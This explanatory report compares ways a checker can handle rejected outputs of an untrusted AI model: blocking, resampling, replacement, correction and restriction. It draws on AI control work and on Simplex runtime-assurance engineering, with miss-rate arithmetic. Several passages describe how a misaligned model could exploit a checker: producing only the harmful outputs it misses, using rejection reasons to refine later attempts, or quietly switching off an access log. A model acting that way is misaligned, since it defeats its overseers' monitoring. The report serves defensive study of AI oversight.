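# Blocking versus substituting the outputs of an untrusted AI model

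## The choices open to a checker that rejects an output

Many systems place a checker between a component that nobody fully trusts and the things that component can affect. The component may be a neural network that flies an aircraft, a program of unknown origin, or a language model that writes code. The checker judges each output before it takes effect. If it rejects an output, it can block it and leave nothing in its place, or substitute another output. Engineers have faced this choice for decades, mostly with machines.

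The same choice now arises with AI models. AI control is the study of how to get useful work from a capable model that may be misaligned, meaning it may pursue aims its developers did not intend. Researchers in the field assume that the model might work against the safeguards around it, and they look for safeguards that work even if it does.

The *untrusted policy* is the model, controller or program whose outputs may be wrong or deliberately harmful. (In control theory and machine learning, a policy is any rule for choosing an action based on the situation.) The *checker* is the trusted component that judges each proposed output before it takes effect.

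### Block, resample, replace, correct, restrict

Suppose a company asks a coding assistant to speed up a slow page in its online shop. The assistant proposes a change in which forty lines make the page faster and one line switches off the log of who has opened customer records. That line may be a mistake or deliberate, but either way the checker rejects the change before it goes live.

*Blocking*, or vetoing, a change means stopping it and putting nothing in its place, so the shop keeps its slow page. Blocking needs no equipment beyond the checker, and it is usually safe for a program that already runs, because the existing version is still there. But in other settings blocking can do harm. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, describe an AI agent that refuses to steer a car as it speeds towards an obstacle, where the refusal itself can cause the crash. Blocking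 can also cause milder harm in software. If the rejected change was the second half of a move from one database to another, stopping there may leave the shop worse off than finishing the move or never starting it.

The checker can *resample*, which means discarding the change and asking the same assistant for another. It can *replace* the change with one from a different source, the *fallback*, which may be a weaker model that the company has better reason to trust, a human programmer, or a patch that someone wrote in advance. It can also *correct* the change, altering it only as much as needed to make it acceptable. Here that means deleting the logging line and keeping the other forty lines. *Substitution* means any of these three, since each puts another output in place of the rejected one.

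One option is to *restrict* the policy in advance, so that it can choose only among outputs already found acceptable. For example, the company might let the assistant edit only the files that draw the page, so that it could never propose a change to the log.

Every option except a plain block requires additional components. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, point out that a system can rely less on a language model only where it can rely more on some other component. Replacing an output requires a second source that can perform the task, and restricting the model to permitted choices requires a way to enforce them that does not depend on the model.

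*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) gives exact definitions of replacement, correction and restriction for machines that learn by trial and error. The function φ(s, a) equals 1 when a verification method shows that action a is safe in situation s, and 0 otherwise.

- Under replacement, the machine carries out the policy's action a if φ(s, a) = 1. Otherwise it carries out ψ(s), which is either a random pick from the verified actions or the command of a failsafe controller. It need have nothing to do with what the policy proposed.
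- Under correction, which they call projection, the machine carries out the action â that minimises dist(a, â) subject to φ(s, â) = 1.
- Under restriction, which they call masking, the policy can choose only from the set of actions with φ(s, a) = 1.

This φ errs in one direction only. It may reject a safe action, but it never passes an unsafe one.

Replacing a rejected output with the closest acceptable one works badly for program code. Krasowski and colleagues note that a distance between actions may not exist when the actions are discrete, and code seems to be an extreme case. Two programs that differ by one character can do opposite things, so "the smallest acceptable change" has no settled meaning. In practice, a corrected program would probably be the original proposal without the parts the checker flagged, and the untrusted policy would still have written the rest. For most changes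 to most programs, there is also no proof that could serve as φ, so the checker is a set of tests or another language model, and it misses some problems.

A working system can mix several responses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker for the coding assistant Claude Code. The checker is a second language model that judges the assistant's riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, before they run. Anthropic calls a rejection a block, but the assistant receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer way, so in this report's terms a rejection is closer to resampling. After three rejections in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the assistant and calls in a human. If no human is available, it ends the process, which is a true block.

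A human is not obviously a better checker than an automatic one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among routine approval prompts. Only 13.6% refused it, while the automatic checker stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty prompts. However, someone called in only after three rejections may well check more carefully than these testers, who faced a steady stream of prompts.

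### Safety, usefulness and leakage

A response to rejection is safer if less harm gets through. A checker can pass a harmful output (a *miss*) or reject a harmless one (a *false alarm*). A miss on the first proposal does the same damage whichever response the system uses, because the response only begins after a rejection. The choice of response matters because things can still go wrong after that point. For example, refusing to steer can cause a crash, a replacement can do damage of its own, or the checker can pass a second harmful proposal.

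False alarms reduce usefulness, which is the share of the work that still gets done. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured this loss on 492 real software issues. A coding agent with one attempt at each issue fixed 32.5% of them. When a language-model checker filtered that attempt, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. The checker also stopped bad patches, but this doesn't raise the score, which measures only usefulness.

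A simple proxy is the *intervention rate*, the share of outputs that the checker changes or stops. Engineers often take finer measurements. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, suggest recording how long the safety mechanism is in control, how much it changes the command, and whether it acts only near the limit. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does. In their example of an elevator, failing to detect a person in the doorway is unacceptable, but a false alarm matters little because people can nearly always take the stairs.

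*Leakage* is what the untrusted policy or its user can infer from the checker's response about the checker or the secrets it protects. A bare rejection reveals one fact about where the checker draws the line, a rejection with a reason reveals more, and a restricted menu reveals the whole permitted set. Silent replacement may reveal nothing to the policy, unless the policy later reads the program and finds code it did not write. The problem predates AI, since a database can reveal a secret by refusing certain questions.

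Whether leakage is harmful depends on the assistant that receives the information. An assistant that made a mistake can use the reason for the rejection to do better, which Anthropic's design relies on, but one with aims of its own could use that reason to prepare its next attempt.

### Faulty and adversarial policies

A *faulty* policy errs by accident, though its errors may be frequent and serious. An *adversarial* policy chooses outputs for their chance of getting past the checker. Hobbs and colleagues draw a similar line between safety, which is freedom from harm, and security, which is freedom from harm by others. Intent is part of that difference.

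Anthropic sorts dangerous actions by an assistant into four kinds. The assistant may be overeager and do more than the user would approve, or it may misjudge how far an action reaches. An attacker's instructions, planted in a file or web page, may hijack it, or it may be misaligned and have a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned its checker to the first two kinds because it had real examples of them.

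A single output, such as a line that switches off the log, often looks the same whether it came from carelessness or from a plan. The two causes affect error rates differently. A miss rate is an average over the harmful outputs that a particular policy happened to produce, and an adversarial policy need not produce a typical selection. If it can tell which 5% of harmful outputs a checker passes, it can produce only those, and the 5% miss rate no longer offers any protection.

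Even without an adversary, a checker's miss rate on one model is a poor guide to its miss rate on another. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises whose tests do not catch every error. The share of a model's wrong programs that passed those tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for the early model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Presumably a stronger model's mistakes look more like right answers. For checkers that give a score, Iyengar could remove a similar effect by resetting the pass mark for each model, but a fixed suite of pass-or-fail tests has no pass mark to reset. A company that upgrades its coding assistant should therefore measure its checker's miss rate again.

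### The arithmetic of repeated draws

Suppose a checker misses 5% of harmful outputs and rejects 2% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 harmless changes, it rejects 20. Blocking loses all 20. A fallback that can do 60% of the tasks completes 12 and loses 8. Redrawing once, which means asking the untrusted model for a second proposal, fails only if the checker rejects that proposal too. If the two verdicts are independent, this happens for 2% of the 20, or 0.4 changes on average.

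Now suppose that every output is harmful and the checker misses 5% of them. Under blocking, a harmful output gets through on 5% of tasks. The figure is the same under replacement if the fallback is harmless. Under resampling, each new draw gives the checker another chance to miss. It catches all k draws with probability 0.95^k, so a harmful output gets through on 1 − 0.95^k of tasks, or 22.6% for five draws.

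| Response | Harmless tasks lost per 1,000 | Tasks that let harm through if every output is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 20 | 5% |
| Replace, with a fallback that can do 60% of tasks | 8 | 5% |
| Resample, up to two draws | 0.4 | 9.75% |
| Resample, up to five draws | practically none | 22.6% |

Most policies will sit somewhere between wholly harmless and wholly harmful, and Iyengar supplies an exact formula for that case. Let p be the chance that a draw is good, τ the share of good draws that the checker accepts, and f the share of bad draws that it accepts. A draw is both good and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = a + f(1 − p). The chance of ending up with a good output within N draws is then

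(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the share of passing outputs that are good, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one output passes. More draws therefore increase the number of outputs accepted without changing their average quality.

Iyengar uses "bad" to mean incorrect, but the formula works equally well for harm. Suppose the checker is the same, with τ = 0.98 and f = 0.05, and the policy's outputs are harmful nine times in ten. Then a = 0.098 and s = 0.143, and 31% of the outputs that pass are harmful. Harmful outputs get through on 4.5% of tasks with one draw and 16.9% with five, approaching 31% with no limit on draws. For a policy that is harmful one time in ten, the rate rises from 0.5% with one draw to under 0.6% with no limit. Redrawing therefore reduces safety very little when the policy is mostly harmless and a great deal when it is not,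 but the operator may not know which policy it has.

The harm from wrong outputs that pass can also outweigh the benefit of correct ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, sampled programs until one passed the HumanEval tests, then ran a more thorough test suite to find the false passes. They awarded 1 point for a correct program and subtracted between 0 and 8 for a wrong one that had passed. Even with no penalty for extra attempts, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a correct one, the best number could be zero. This is partly because problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a pass on a hard problem is more likely to be false.

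That pattern already breaks the table's assumption that every task has the same error rates and that one verdict on a task carries no information about the next. Iyengar shows that such an assumption can be far off. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries at each would produce a correct answer to 96% of them. Using each problem's measured rate, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. Checkers' errors cluster too. On another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight language-model judges, so a second opinion often repeats the first one's mistake. Samani and Atkeson expect similar errors wherever models share training data or context.

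Clustering makes resampling less useful than the table suggests. If the checker rejects a harmless change because the task itself requires deleting files, it will probably reject every redraw as well, and the loss stays near 20 instead of falling to 0.4. On the side of safety, clustering helps. Imagine a checker that is blind to all harm on 5% of tasks and catches everything on the rest: five draws then let harm through on 5% of tasks, the same as one draw. In general, if draws on each task are independent and each task has its own fixed miss rate, with an average of 5%, then 22.6% is the worst that five draws can do. (The function 1 − (1 − m)^5 is concave in m, so spreading the rates out can only lower the average.)

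That bound does not apply to an adversarial policy, which need not draw at random and can use information from each rejection in its next attempt. The true figure could therefore be higher than 22.6%.

The choice of response also affects how strict the checker should be. The first stage of Anthropic's two-stage checker is a quick, strict filter that, on its own, rejects 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones. A slower second stage reviews whatever the filter flags, which lowers false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. Anthropic measured the misses on only 52 real overeager actions, so those figures are rough. A false alarm rate of 8.5% would be intolerable if every rejection ended the job. With one independent redraw, however, the quick filter alone would lose only about 0.7% of harmless actions and let through 12.8% of harmful ones. The full checker with a plain block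 loses 0.4% and lets through 17%. The exact numbers depend on the redraw being independent, but it seems right that a checker can be stricter when each rejection does less harm.

A cap on retries matters because, at a miss rate of 17%, an assistant that proposed only harmful actions would get one through within three attempts about 43% of the time.

### Runtime assurance

Much of the evidence on these responses comes from *runtime assurance*, the branch of engineering concerned with supervising controllers that nobody has been able to verify. In the standard layout described by Hobbs and colleagues, a primary controller, which may be a pilot or a neural network, issues a desired command. A separate mechanism passes the command on unaltered if it is safe and changes it if it is not. The mechanism's first priority is to keep the system within its limits, and its second is to stay as close as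 possible to the desired command. Engineers have reinvented this idea many times, under names that include safety filtering, sandboxing and emergency braking.

Certification is a large part of the motive. Commercial aviation requires that the gravest failures occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and a large neural network is usually too complex for anyone to prove that it meets such a standard. The mechanism is easier to verify because it deals only with the limits, not the mission. That verification also stays valid when someone replaces the primary controller. A language-model checker offers no comparable assurance, because its miss rates run to several per cent and change with the policy.

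The guarantee, where engineers can get one, holds whatever the primary controller does. Nothing in the proof refers to intent, so it should cover a hostile controller as well as a broken one, as long as the controller can act only through the commands that the mechanism filters. But this is an inference from machines, and Samani and Atkeson note that a filter stops only the violations its model of the world can predict. No equations like the well-known ones for an aircraft's motion predict what a change to a shop's software will do to its customers. The mechanism also has to step in while the fallback can still rescue the situation.

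Pandya and colleagues apply the same design to language-model agents. Their safety filter has a monitor that predicts whether an action will lead to harm later, a fallback policy that supplies a safe action, and a rule for when to intervene. They argue that most existing guardrails for language models consist of little more than a monitor, which leaves open what to do once it has flagged something. They train the monitor and the fallback together on the outcomes of simulated driving and online shopping. Because the resulting filter is a learned approximation, it has error rates instead of the proof that the engineers' version would have.

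Hobbs and colleagues warn that a supervising mechanism adds parts that can fail and gives an attacker more targets. They advise against using one where a simple controller that engineers can verify outright would be enough. They also raise the objection that the supervising mechanism itself needs checking, and that a second mechanism to supervise it would need a third. Advocates of Simplex, a design that switches from an unproven controller to a proven one, answer this objection by keeping the switch and the backup controller simple enough to verify.

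## Simplex, which switches from an unproven controller to a proven one

Simplex began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running. Factories had a similar need. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that rejected a tested improvement to its process because the last change to the control code had halted production and cost thousands of dollars. The standard safeguard was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority, but this does not help with upgrades. Upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect because the others outvote them, while upgrading the majority means that a bug in the new version makes the whole system fail.

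Sha and his co-authors let the versions differ instead. Two controllers can issue different commands as long as each keeps the system within its limits, so a new controller can run the system while a trusted one stands by. They demonstrated this with a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum (a rod that topples without constant correction). They invited audiences to rewrite the control program while it ran and insert any bugs they liked, and the balancing never got worse. A second prototype, with three computers, was built to withstand sabotage of any one of them, even by someone with full administrator rights.

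Lui Sha gave the idea its general form in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. The fast program runs inside a wrapper that lets it reorder the items but not add, delete or alter any. When it finishes, a quick check shows whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is correct no matter who wrote the fast program.

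Commands to moving machines are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a single steering command is correct. Sha instead checks whether the proven controller could still recover the machine after the command is carried out, which is easier to test. The system rejects the command if recovery might not be possible, and otherwise accepts it without establishing that it is correct. He cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new flight controller and a second one based on control laws that Boeing developed for the 747 and had used for over 25 years. While the new controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the second one can keep it stable.

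The design has three parts:

- The *advanced controller* is the untrusted policy. It performs well, but nobody has proved it safe.
- The *verified fallback*, which engineers usually call the baseline controller, comes with a proof that it keeps the system safe from a stated set of situations.
- The *decision module* is the checker. At fixed intervals it applies a *switching rule*, which determines when the fallback takes over, and in most versions a *return rule*, which determines when the advanced controller gets control back.

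The advanced controller must also not be able to corrupt the other two parts or use up the computing time they need. In the 1995 design, each group of programs normally runs in its own area of memory. The fallback can also have priority on the processor, so an advanced controller stuck in a loop cannot delay it.

### Recoverable states

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies every safety constraint. An admissible state is *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the system admissible from then on. Some admissible states are not recoverable because a machine has momentum, and the fallback may be unable to slow or turn it before it violates a constraint.

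A car heading for a wall at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs v²/2b = 400/10 = 40 m to stop, where v is its speed and b its braking rate. At 39 m from the wall, the car has not hit anything, so its state is admissible. But the state is no longer recoverable, because even full braking will end in a collision.

A decision module that tested only whether the next state was admissible would act far too late. If it checked every 0.1 s, it would pass every command until the wall was about 2 m away. Full braking from there would only reduce the impact speed to 19.5 m/s.

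The decision module therefore has to test whether the next state is recoverable. It must also allow for whatever the advanced controller can do before the next check. Suppose the car can accelerate at 2 m/s². In the worst case, over the next 0.1 s:

- it travels 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m
- it reaches 20.2 m/s
- it then needs 20.2²/10 = 40.8 m to stop.

The switch must therefore happen while at least 42.8 m remain.

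This rule assumes the worst possible command. If the decision module has access to the actual command, it can be less strict. At 42.5 m, for example, it would reject full acceleration but allow the car to coast, since coasting uses up 2 m and leaves 40.5 m.

Less frequent checks make the rule stricter. With one check per second, the car could travel 21 m and reach 22 m/s before the next check, so the switch would have to happen at 69.4 m. If the comparison carries over to language models, approving a single script that runs hundreds of commands is like leaving a long interval between checks, so the checker should require a wider margin before approving it.

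### A block is also an action

Suppose the car is 42 m from the wall and the advanced controller commands it to accelerate. The decision module rejects the command and sends nothing in its place, so the car coasts. A tenth of a second later, the car is 40 m away and still moving at 20 m/s. This is the last moment when full braking can stop it before the wall. If the decision module withholds the next command as well, the car is 38 m away and a collision is certain. If it withholds every command, the car hits the wall at full speed 2.1 seconds after the first rejection, even though the decision module has blocked every dangerous command.

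Blocking a command in effect selects the machine's default behaviour. A car might coast, while another machine might keep following its last instruction. The decision module has to test that behaviour as it would any other command. A car coasting towards a wall will always crash, but Hobbs and colleagues show that, in a standard model of orbital motion, a spacecraft on a suitable closed path around another can coast indefinitely without coming too close.

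In the 1995 design, the fallback, called a safety unit, is optional. It is intended for plants that are not *fail-safe*, meaning they can do damage when something in them fails. Where stopping is harmless, blocking the output is enough. Whether stopping is harmless seems to be the right test for AI agents too, though this is an inference from machines.

### How engineers derive a switching rule

The car's rule is easy to work out because it involves only distance and speed, and because the best fallback is obvious. For an aircraft or a power grid, most of the effort goes into finding the recoverable states.

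The earliest method uses a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that falls whenever the fallback is in control. If every state below some energy level is admissible, those states are all recoverable, because the fallback keeps the energy from rising. A computer can find such a function quickly when the equations of the machine and the fallback are linear.

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight on a damped spring, whose position x₁ and speed x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. They use the function

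V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse that covers about 69% of the allowed square. Some states outside the ellipse are recoverable too, but this proof does not cover them, so a switching rule based on it has to treat them as dangerous.

A *barrier certificate* demands less. It is a function B that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in the starting states, and never rises while the fallback is in control. The system can then never reach an unsafe state under the fallback, even if it never settles down. For the car, with d as the distance to the wall in metres, one barrier certificate is

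B = v²/10 − d.

Under full braking, the stopping distance and the distance to the wall shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant. At 20 m/s, B is −5 when the wall is 45 m away and +1 when it is 39 m away. The recoverable states are those with B ≤ 0.

For more complicated systems, *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) uses software to search for a suitable polynomial. A separate solver then checks the result, because numerical errors can make the search return a false certificate.

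The third method is *reachability analysis*, which computes all the states that a system could reach. The exact set usually can't be computed, so engineers compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. This works for many kinds of machine, but the amount of computation tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables, and the overestimate tends to grow as the analysis covers a longer period.

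Yang and colleagues combine the last two methods. They use a barrier certificate to find the recoverable states, which involves the whole future, and reachability analysis only for the short interval until the next check. The advanced controller stays in charge if two conditions hold:

- No unsafe state is reachable during the interval.
- Every state reachable at the end of the interval is recoverable.

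The proof that Simplex works is by induction. The system starts in a recoverable state, and every command that passes the test leaves it in one. So when a command fails, the proven controller takes over from a recoverable state.

The proof holds regardless of the advanced controller's intent, but only if the hardware works and the model of the machine is accurate.

Cautious assumptions in the proof make the system less useful. Suppose the car's engineers assume wet-road braking of 4 m/s² so that one rule covers all weather. The fallback must then take over at 53.0 m instead of 42.8 m, and on a dry road every takeover in those extra ten metres is a false alarm. A rule can be less cautious if the computer does part of the analysis while the machine is running, starting from the machine's current state. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) reports that this more than doubled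 the verifiable region for an inverted pendulum.

### Giving control back

The fallback usually performs worse than the advanced controller, so most systems need a rule for returning control to the advanced controller. Hobbs and colleagues call a system *unlatched* if it returns control as soon as the switching rule allows it. A *latched* system keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition holds, for example until a fixed time has passed or a human has assessed the problem.

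Unlatched systems can switch rapidly back and forth, which engineers call *chatter*. Suppose the fallback takes over the car with 42.7 m remaining. The car's margin, meaning the remaining distance minus the stopping distance, is 2.7 m. Full braking keeps that margin constant, but an interval of acceleration would use up less of it as the car slows down. After 0.2 s of braking, the car is moving at 19 m/s and an interval of acceleration would use up 2.67 m, so the switching rule returns control to the advanced controller. If that controller accelerates again, only 3 cm of margin are left, and the fallback then has to brake almost to a standstill.

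Chatter does not invalidate the safety proof, but Hobbs and colleagues note that it can wear out actuators and give passengers an abrupt ride. The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. Mehmood and colleagues calculate λ, the most the margin can shrink in one interval. The fallback takes over when the margin is below λ and returns control only when the margin exceeds mλ, where m is greater than 1. The advanced controller can then keep control for at least m intervals. With m = 5, the fallback would slow the car to about 3.8 m/s before handing it back.

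These rules depend on the state of the machine, not on what is wrong with the advanced controller. A controller with a permanent fault gets control back as soon as the danger has passed, and may cause the same danger again. This repeated switching is wasteful, but it is safe where there is a proof.

Returning control is riskier with a language model and a checker that misses some harmful outputs, because each return gives the model another chance to get one past the checker, just as repeated draws do. A return rule for an AI model should therefore probably depend on the model's record or a human review, as well as on whether the current situation is safe.

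### Keeping the advanced controller in charge for longer

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, a team based mainly in Graz and Vienna, built a program that constructs switching rules and improves them while the system runs. It starts with a small region of states that it has proved recoverable. When the advanced controller issues a command that could leave this region, the program proceeds as follows:

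1. It tries to prove that the fallback could also recover from the new states. If the proof succeeds, it adds those states to the region and lets the command through.
2. If the proof fails, it searches for a *patch*, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region. If it finds one, it builds the patch into the fallback and again lets the command through.
3. If both attempts fail, the fallback takes over.

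Their simplest example is a quantity that must stay between −3 and 8, with an advanced controller that pushes it as high as it can. The first proof covers only −1 to 2, and a further proof raises the upper end to 4. Above 4, the original fallback would overshoot the limit, but two patches extend the range to 6 and then to 8.

They also tested the method on simulated cars, using models of the Formula 1 tracks at Spielberg and Silverstone. In one set of runs, each 15,000 control cycles or 7.5 laps long, the fallback intervened 123 to 268 times per run, or in 0.8% to 1.8% of cycles. The rate depended on how large an area the program tried to prove safe at once. Small areas were easier to prove safe and led to fewer interventions, but they required 2,945 successful proofs, compared with 803 for the largest areas. In longer runs, the proven region gradually adapted to the car's usual line, and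 the number of new proofs settled at around 40 per lap.

Only some of these steps are fast enough to run while the vehicle is moving. On a desktop computer, computing the initial region took about 20 minutes, each further proof less than a second, and a check without a new proof about 10 milliseconds. If a proof cannot finish in time, the fallback takes over temporarily and the system can use the result later. Searching for patches over ten laps took 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 hours at Silverstone, so the team recommends doing this in a simulator beforehand.

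However, the simulated car can change speed instantly, so stopping is a safe fallback almost anywhere on the track. A real car takes some distance to stop, so it would probably need more interventions.

The method also helps little when the advanced controller always pushes towards the limit. In another test, the advanced controller kept filling a pair of water tanks, and the system ended up switching rapidly between the two controllers with the tanks nearly full.

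In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) do the slow proofs in advance, separately for different conditions, and give the system several fallbacks. Their test case is a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. For each fallback, they calculate the recoverable states for each range of path curvature. This took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. While the robot drives, the decision module looks up the curvatures just ahead and uses only the results that apply to them.

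The advanced controller may continue as long as at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state. The experiments used two versions of the same path-following program as fallbacks. One drives at up to 1 m/s and can recover from more situations, while the other drives at up to 1.5 m/s and usually recovers sooner. Once a fallback takes over, the decision module can switch to a faster one when that is safe.

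Jäger and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each arrangement, and in each run they reversed the advanced controller's steering for three seconds.

| Fallbacks available | Mean distance from path at takeover | Mean recovery time | Largest distance from path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow only | 0.406 m | 2.8 s | 0.982 m |
| Fast only | 0.392 m | 2.3 s | 0.964 m |
| Both | 0.439 m | 2.5 s | 0.967 m |

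With both fallbacks, the advanced controller could stray about 12% further before a takeover than with the fast fallback alone, and the robot still never left its 1 m corridor. The comparison with the slow fallback is harder to interpret because the advanced controller also drove more slowly in those runs.

In simulation, predicting the robot's position one control step (0.05 s) ahead was enough, but on the real robot the same setting let it stray as far as 11.4 m from its path. The proofs left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, and Jäger and colleagues compensated by predicting further ahead, which makes the fallback take over earlier. At 0.5 s, the robot stayed within 1 m of its path with either fallback alone, but with both together it exceeded that limit in 3 of 43 interventions, by up to 11 cm. At 0.75 s, it never strayed more than 0.69 m under any arrangement.

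So the arrangement that gave the advanced controller the most freedom in simulation also needed the widest safety margin in practice. The 0.75 s figure comes from trial and error, and no proof supports it.

The checks took 0.028 ms on average, and 4.13 ms at worst, out of each 50 ms control step. In a final test on an urban track, the advanced controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, and the team used a lookahead of 0.6 s. The proven controller took over briefly once in each of three runs, not counting takeovers at the start and finish, and the vehicle stayed within 0.41 m of the path.

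Engineers are now proposing Simplex for systems that include language models. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models. In their scheme, such a model helps turn sensor readings into an explicit description of objects, positions and rules, and a Simplex layer underneath can hand control to a verified controller. They warn that errors in perception carry over into that description. A decision module that relies on it could then classify an unrecoverable state as recoverable, much as the robot's did when its model left out wheel slip.

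For a language model that edits software, there are no equations for calculating which states are recoverable, and nobody has a fallback proven to be able to restore a company's computer systems. Even for physical machines, a verified fallback is often hard to obtain. One later variant of Simplex keeps a checked plan in reserve instead.

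## Black-Box Simplex, which keeps a checked plan in reserve

A verified fallback is easiest to obtain when a machine's equations and limits are linear, because a standard computation then produces both the fallback and the switching rule. No standard computation does this for nonlinear machines. Engineers often do have a controller for them that usually works but that nobody can prove safe, such as a neural network or a program that searches for good commands by simulating their effects.

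*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) describes Black-Box Simplex, a design in which nobody has to verify either the advanced controller or the fallback. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines run by software.) Instead, the fallback must write out a complete plan in every cycle. The decision module checks each plan while the machine is running and stores the last one that passed.

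### One cycle

Each cycle begins with a checked plan already in store.

1. The advanced controller proposes a single command.
2. The fallback writes a plan that starts with this command and ends in a situation where staying safe is easy.
3. The decision module checks the plan against a model of the machine. A plan that passes overwrites the stored one, and a plan that fails changes nothing.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the decision module deletes that command from the plan. If only one command is left, it stays in store and the machine repeats it.

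The car from the previous section is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s² and gets a new command every 0.1 s. At 42.5 m from the wall, the advanced controller proposes to coast, and the fallback adds full braking until the car stops. The car would travel 2 m while coasting and 40 m while braking, stopping half a metre short of the wall. The plan passes, and the car coasts. At 40.5 m, the advanced controller proposes to coast again. That would leave 38.5 m for a stop that takes 40 m, so any plan that starts this way fails. The car therefore carries out the next command in the stored plan, which is to brake.

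The same thing happens if the fallback is at fault. Suppose that at 40.5 m the advanced controller sensibly proposes to brake, but a bug makes the fallback continue the plan with acceleration. The plan fails the check, and the car brakes because that is the next step in the stored plan. The decision module also rejects a plan if checking it takes too long.

The design also needs a safe plan to start from. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues argue in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* that this plan is much easier to supply than a proven fallback. The starting plan has to work from only one state, while a proven fallback has to work from every state the advanced controller is allowed to reach. For a parked robot, the starting plan can be to stay parked.

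### The two theorems

Mehmood and co-authors call a plan *permanently safe* if the machine satisfies every safety constraint while it carries out the plan and then repeats the last command forever. This must hold for every disturbance the model allows. A decision module is *correct* if it accepts only permanently safe plans.

By the safety theorem, a machine that starts with a permanently safe plan in store and has a correct decision module never violates a constraint, whatever the advanced controller and the fallback produce. The proof is by induction. If the stored plan is permanently safe at the start of a cycle, the decision module either keeps it or swaps it for another permanently safe plan. After the machine carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state. Every command therefore comes from a permanently safe plan.

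A decision module that rejects every plan also meets this definition of correct, since it never accepts an unsafe one. With such a module, the theorem would still hold even though the parked robot would never move.

The transparency theorem deals with usefulness. A command is *recoverable* if a permanently safe plan exists from the state it leads to, whatever the disturbance. The fallback is *optimal* if it finds a permanently safe plan that starts with the proposed command whenever there is one. The decision module is optimal if it accepts all permanently safe plans and no others. If the advanced controller proposes only recoverable commands and the other two parts are optimal, the machine carries out every command it proposes. The proof follows a single cycle: a safe plan exists, so the fallback finds it, the decision module accepts it, and the machine carries out its first command. (This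 requires one plan that works for all the disturbances, because the fallback writes the plan before it can know which of them will occur.)

Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that optimal parts are rarely practical. But the proof covers one cycle at a time, so the machine follows the advanced controller in any cycle where the fallback finds a safe plan and the check finishes. Engineers can improve the fallback later without redoing the safety proof. A bad fallback makes the machine less useful, whereas in ordinary Simplex it could cause a crash.

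### Robots that cross a circle

In the first case study, simulated robots start at rest, evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 10 units, and each has to reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units from the others. Both controllers choose accelerations by looking ten 0.3-second steps ahead. The advanced controller steers the robots towards their targets, while the fallback steers them out of the circle. Mehmood and his co-authors made both controllers unreliable by cutting short the search for good commands.

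A plan passes if the robots keep their distance throughout and end up moving in straight lines that never cross. In a run with seven robots, the fallback's plan at step 11 would have sent two robots across each other's paths. The decision module rejected it, and the stored plan took all seven to safety. In a run with twelve robots, the decision module rejected ten plans. All twelve robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. (The paper gives only this count, without the total number of steps needed to work out an intervention rate.)

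Checking took well under the 300 ms cycle. When sensor readings are uncertain, the decision module needs reachability analysis, which took about 1.5 ms for seven robots on a laptop. Adding random disturbances at each step raised this to about 2 ms.

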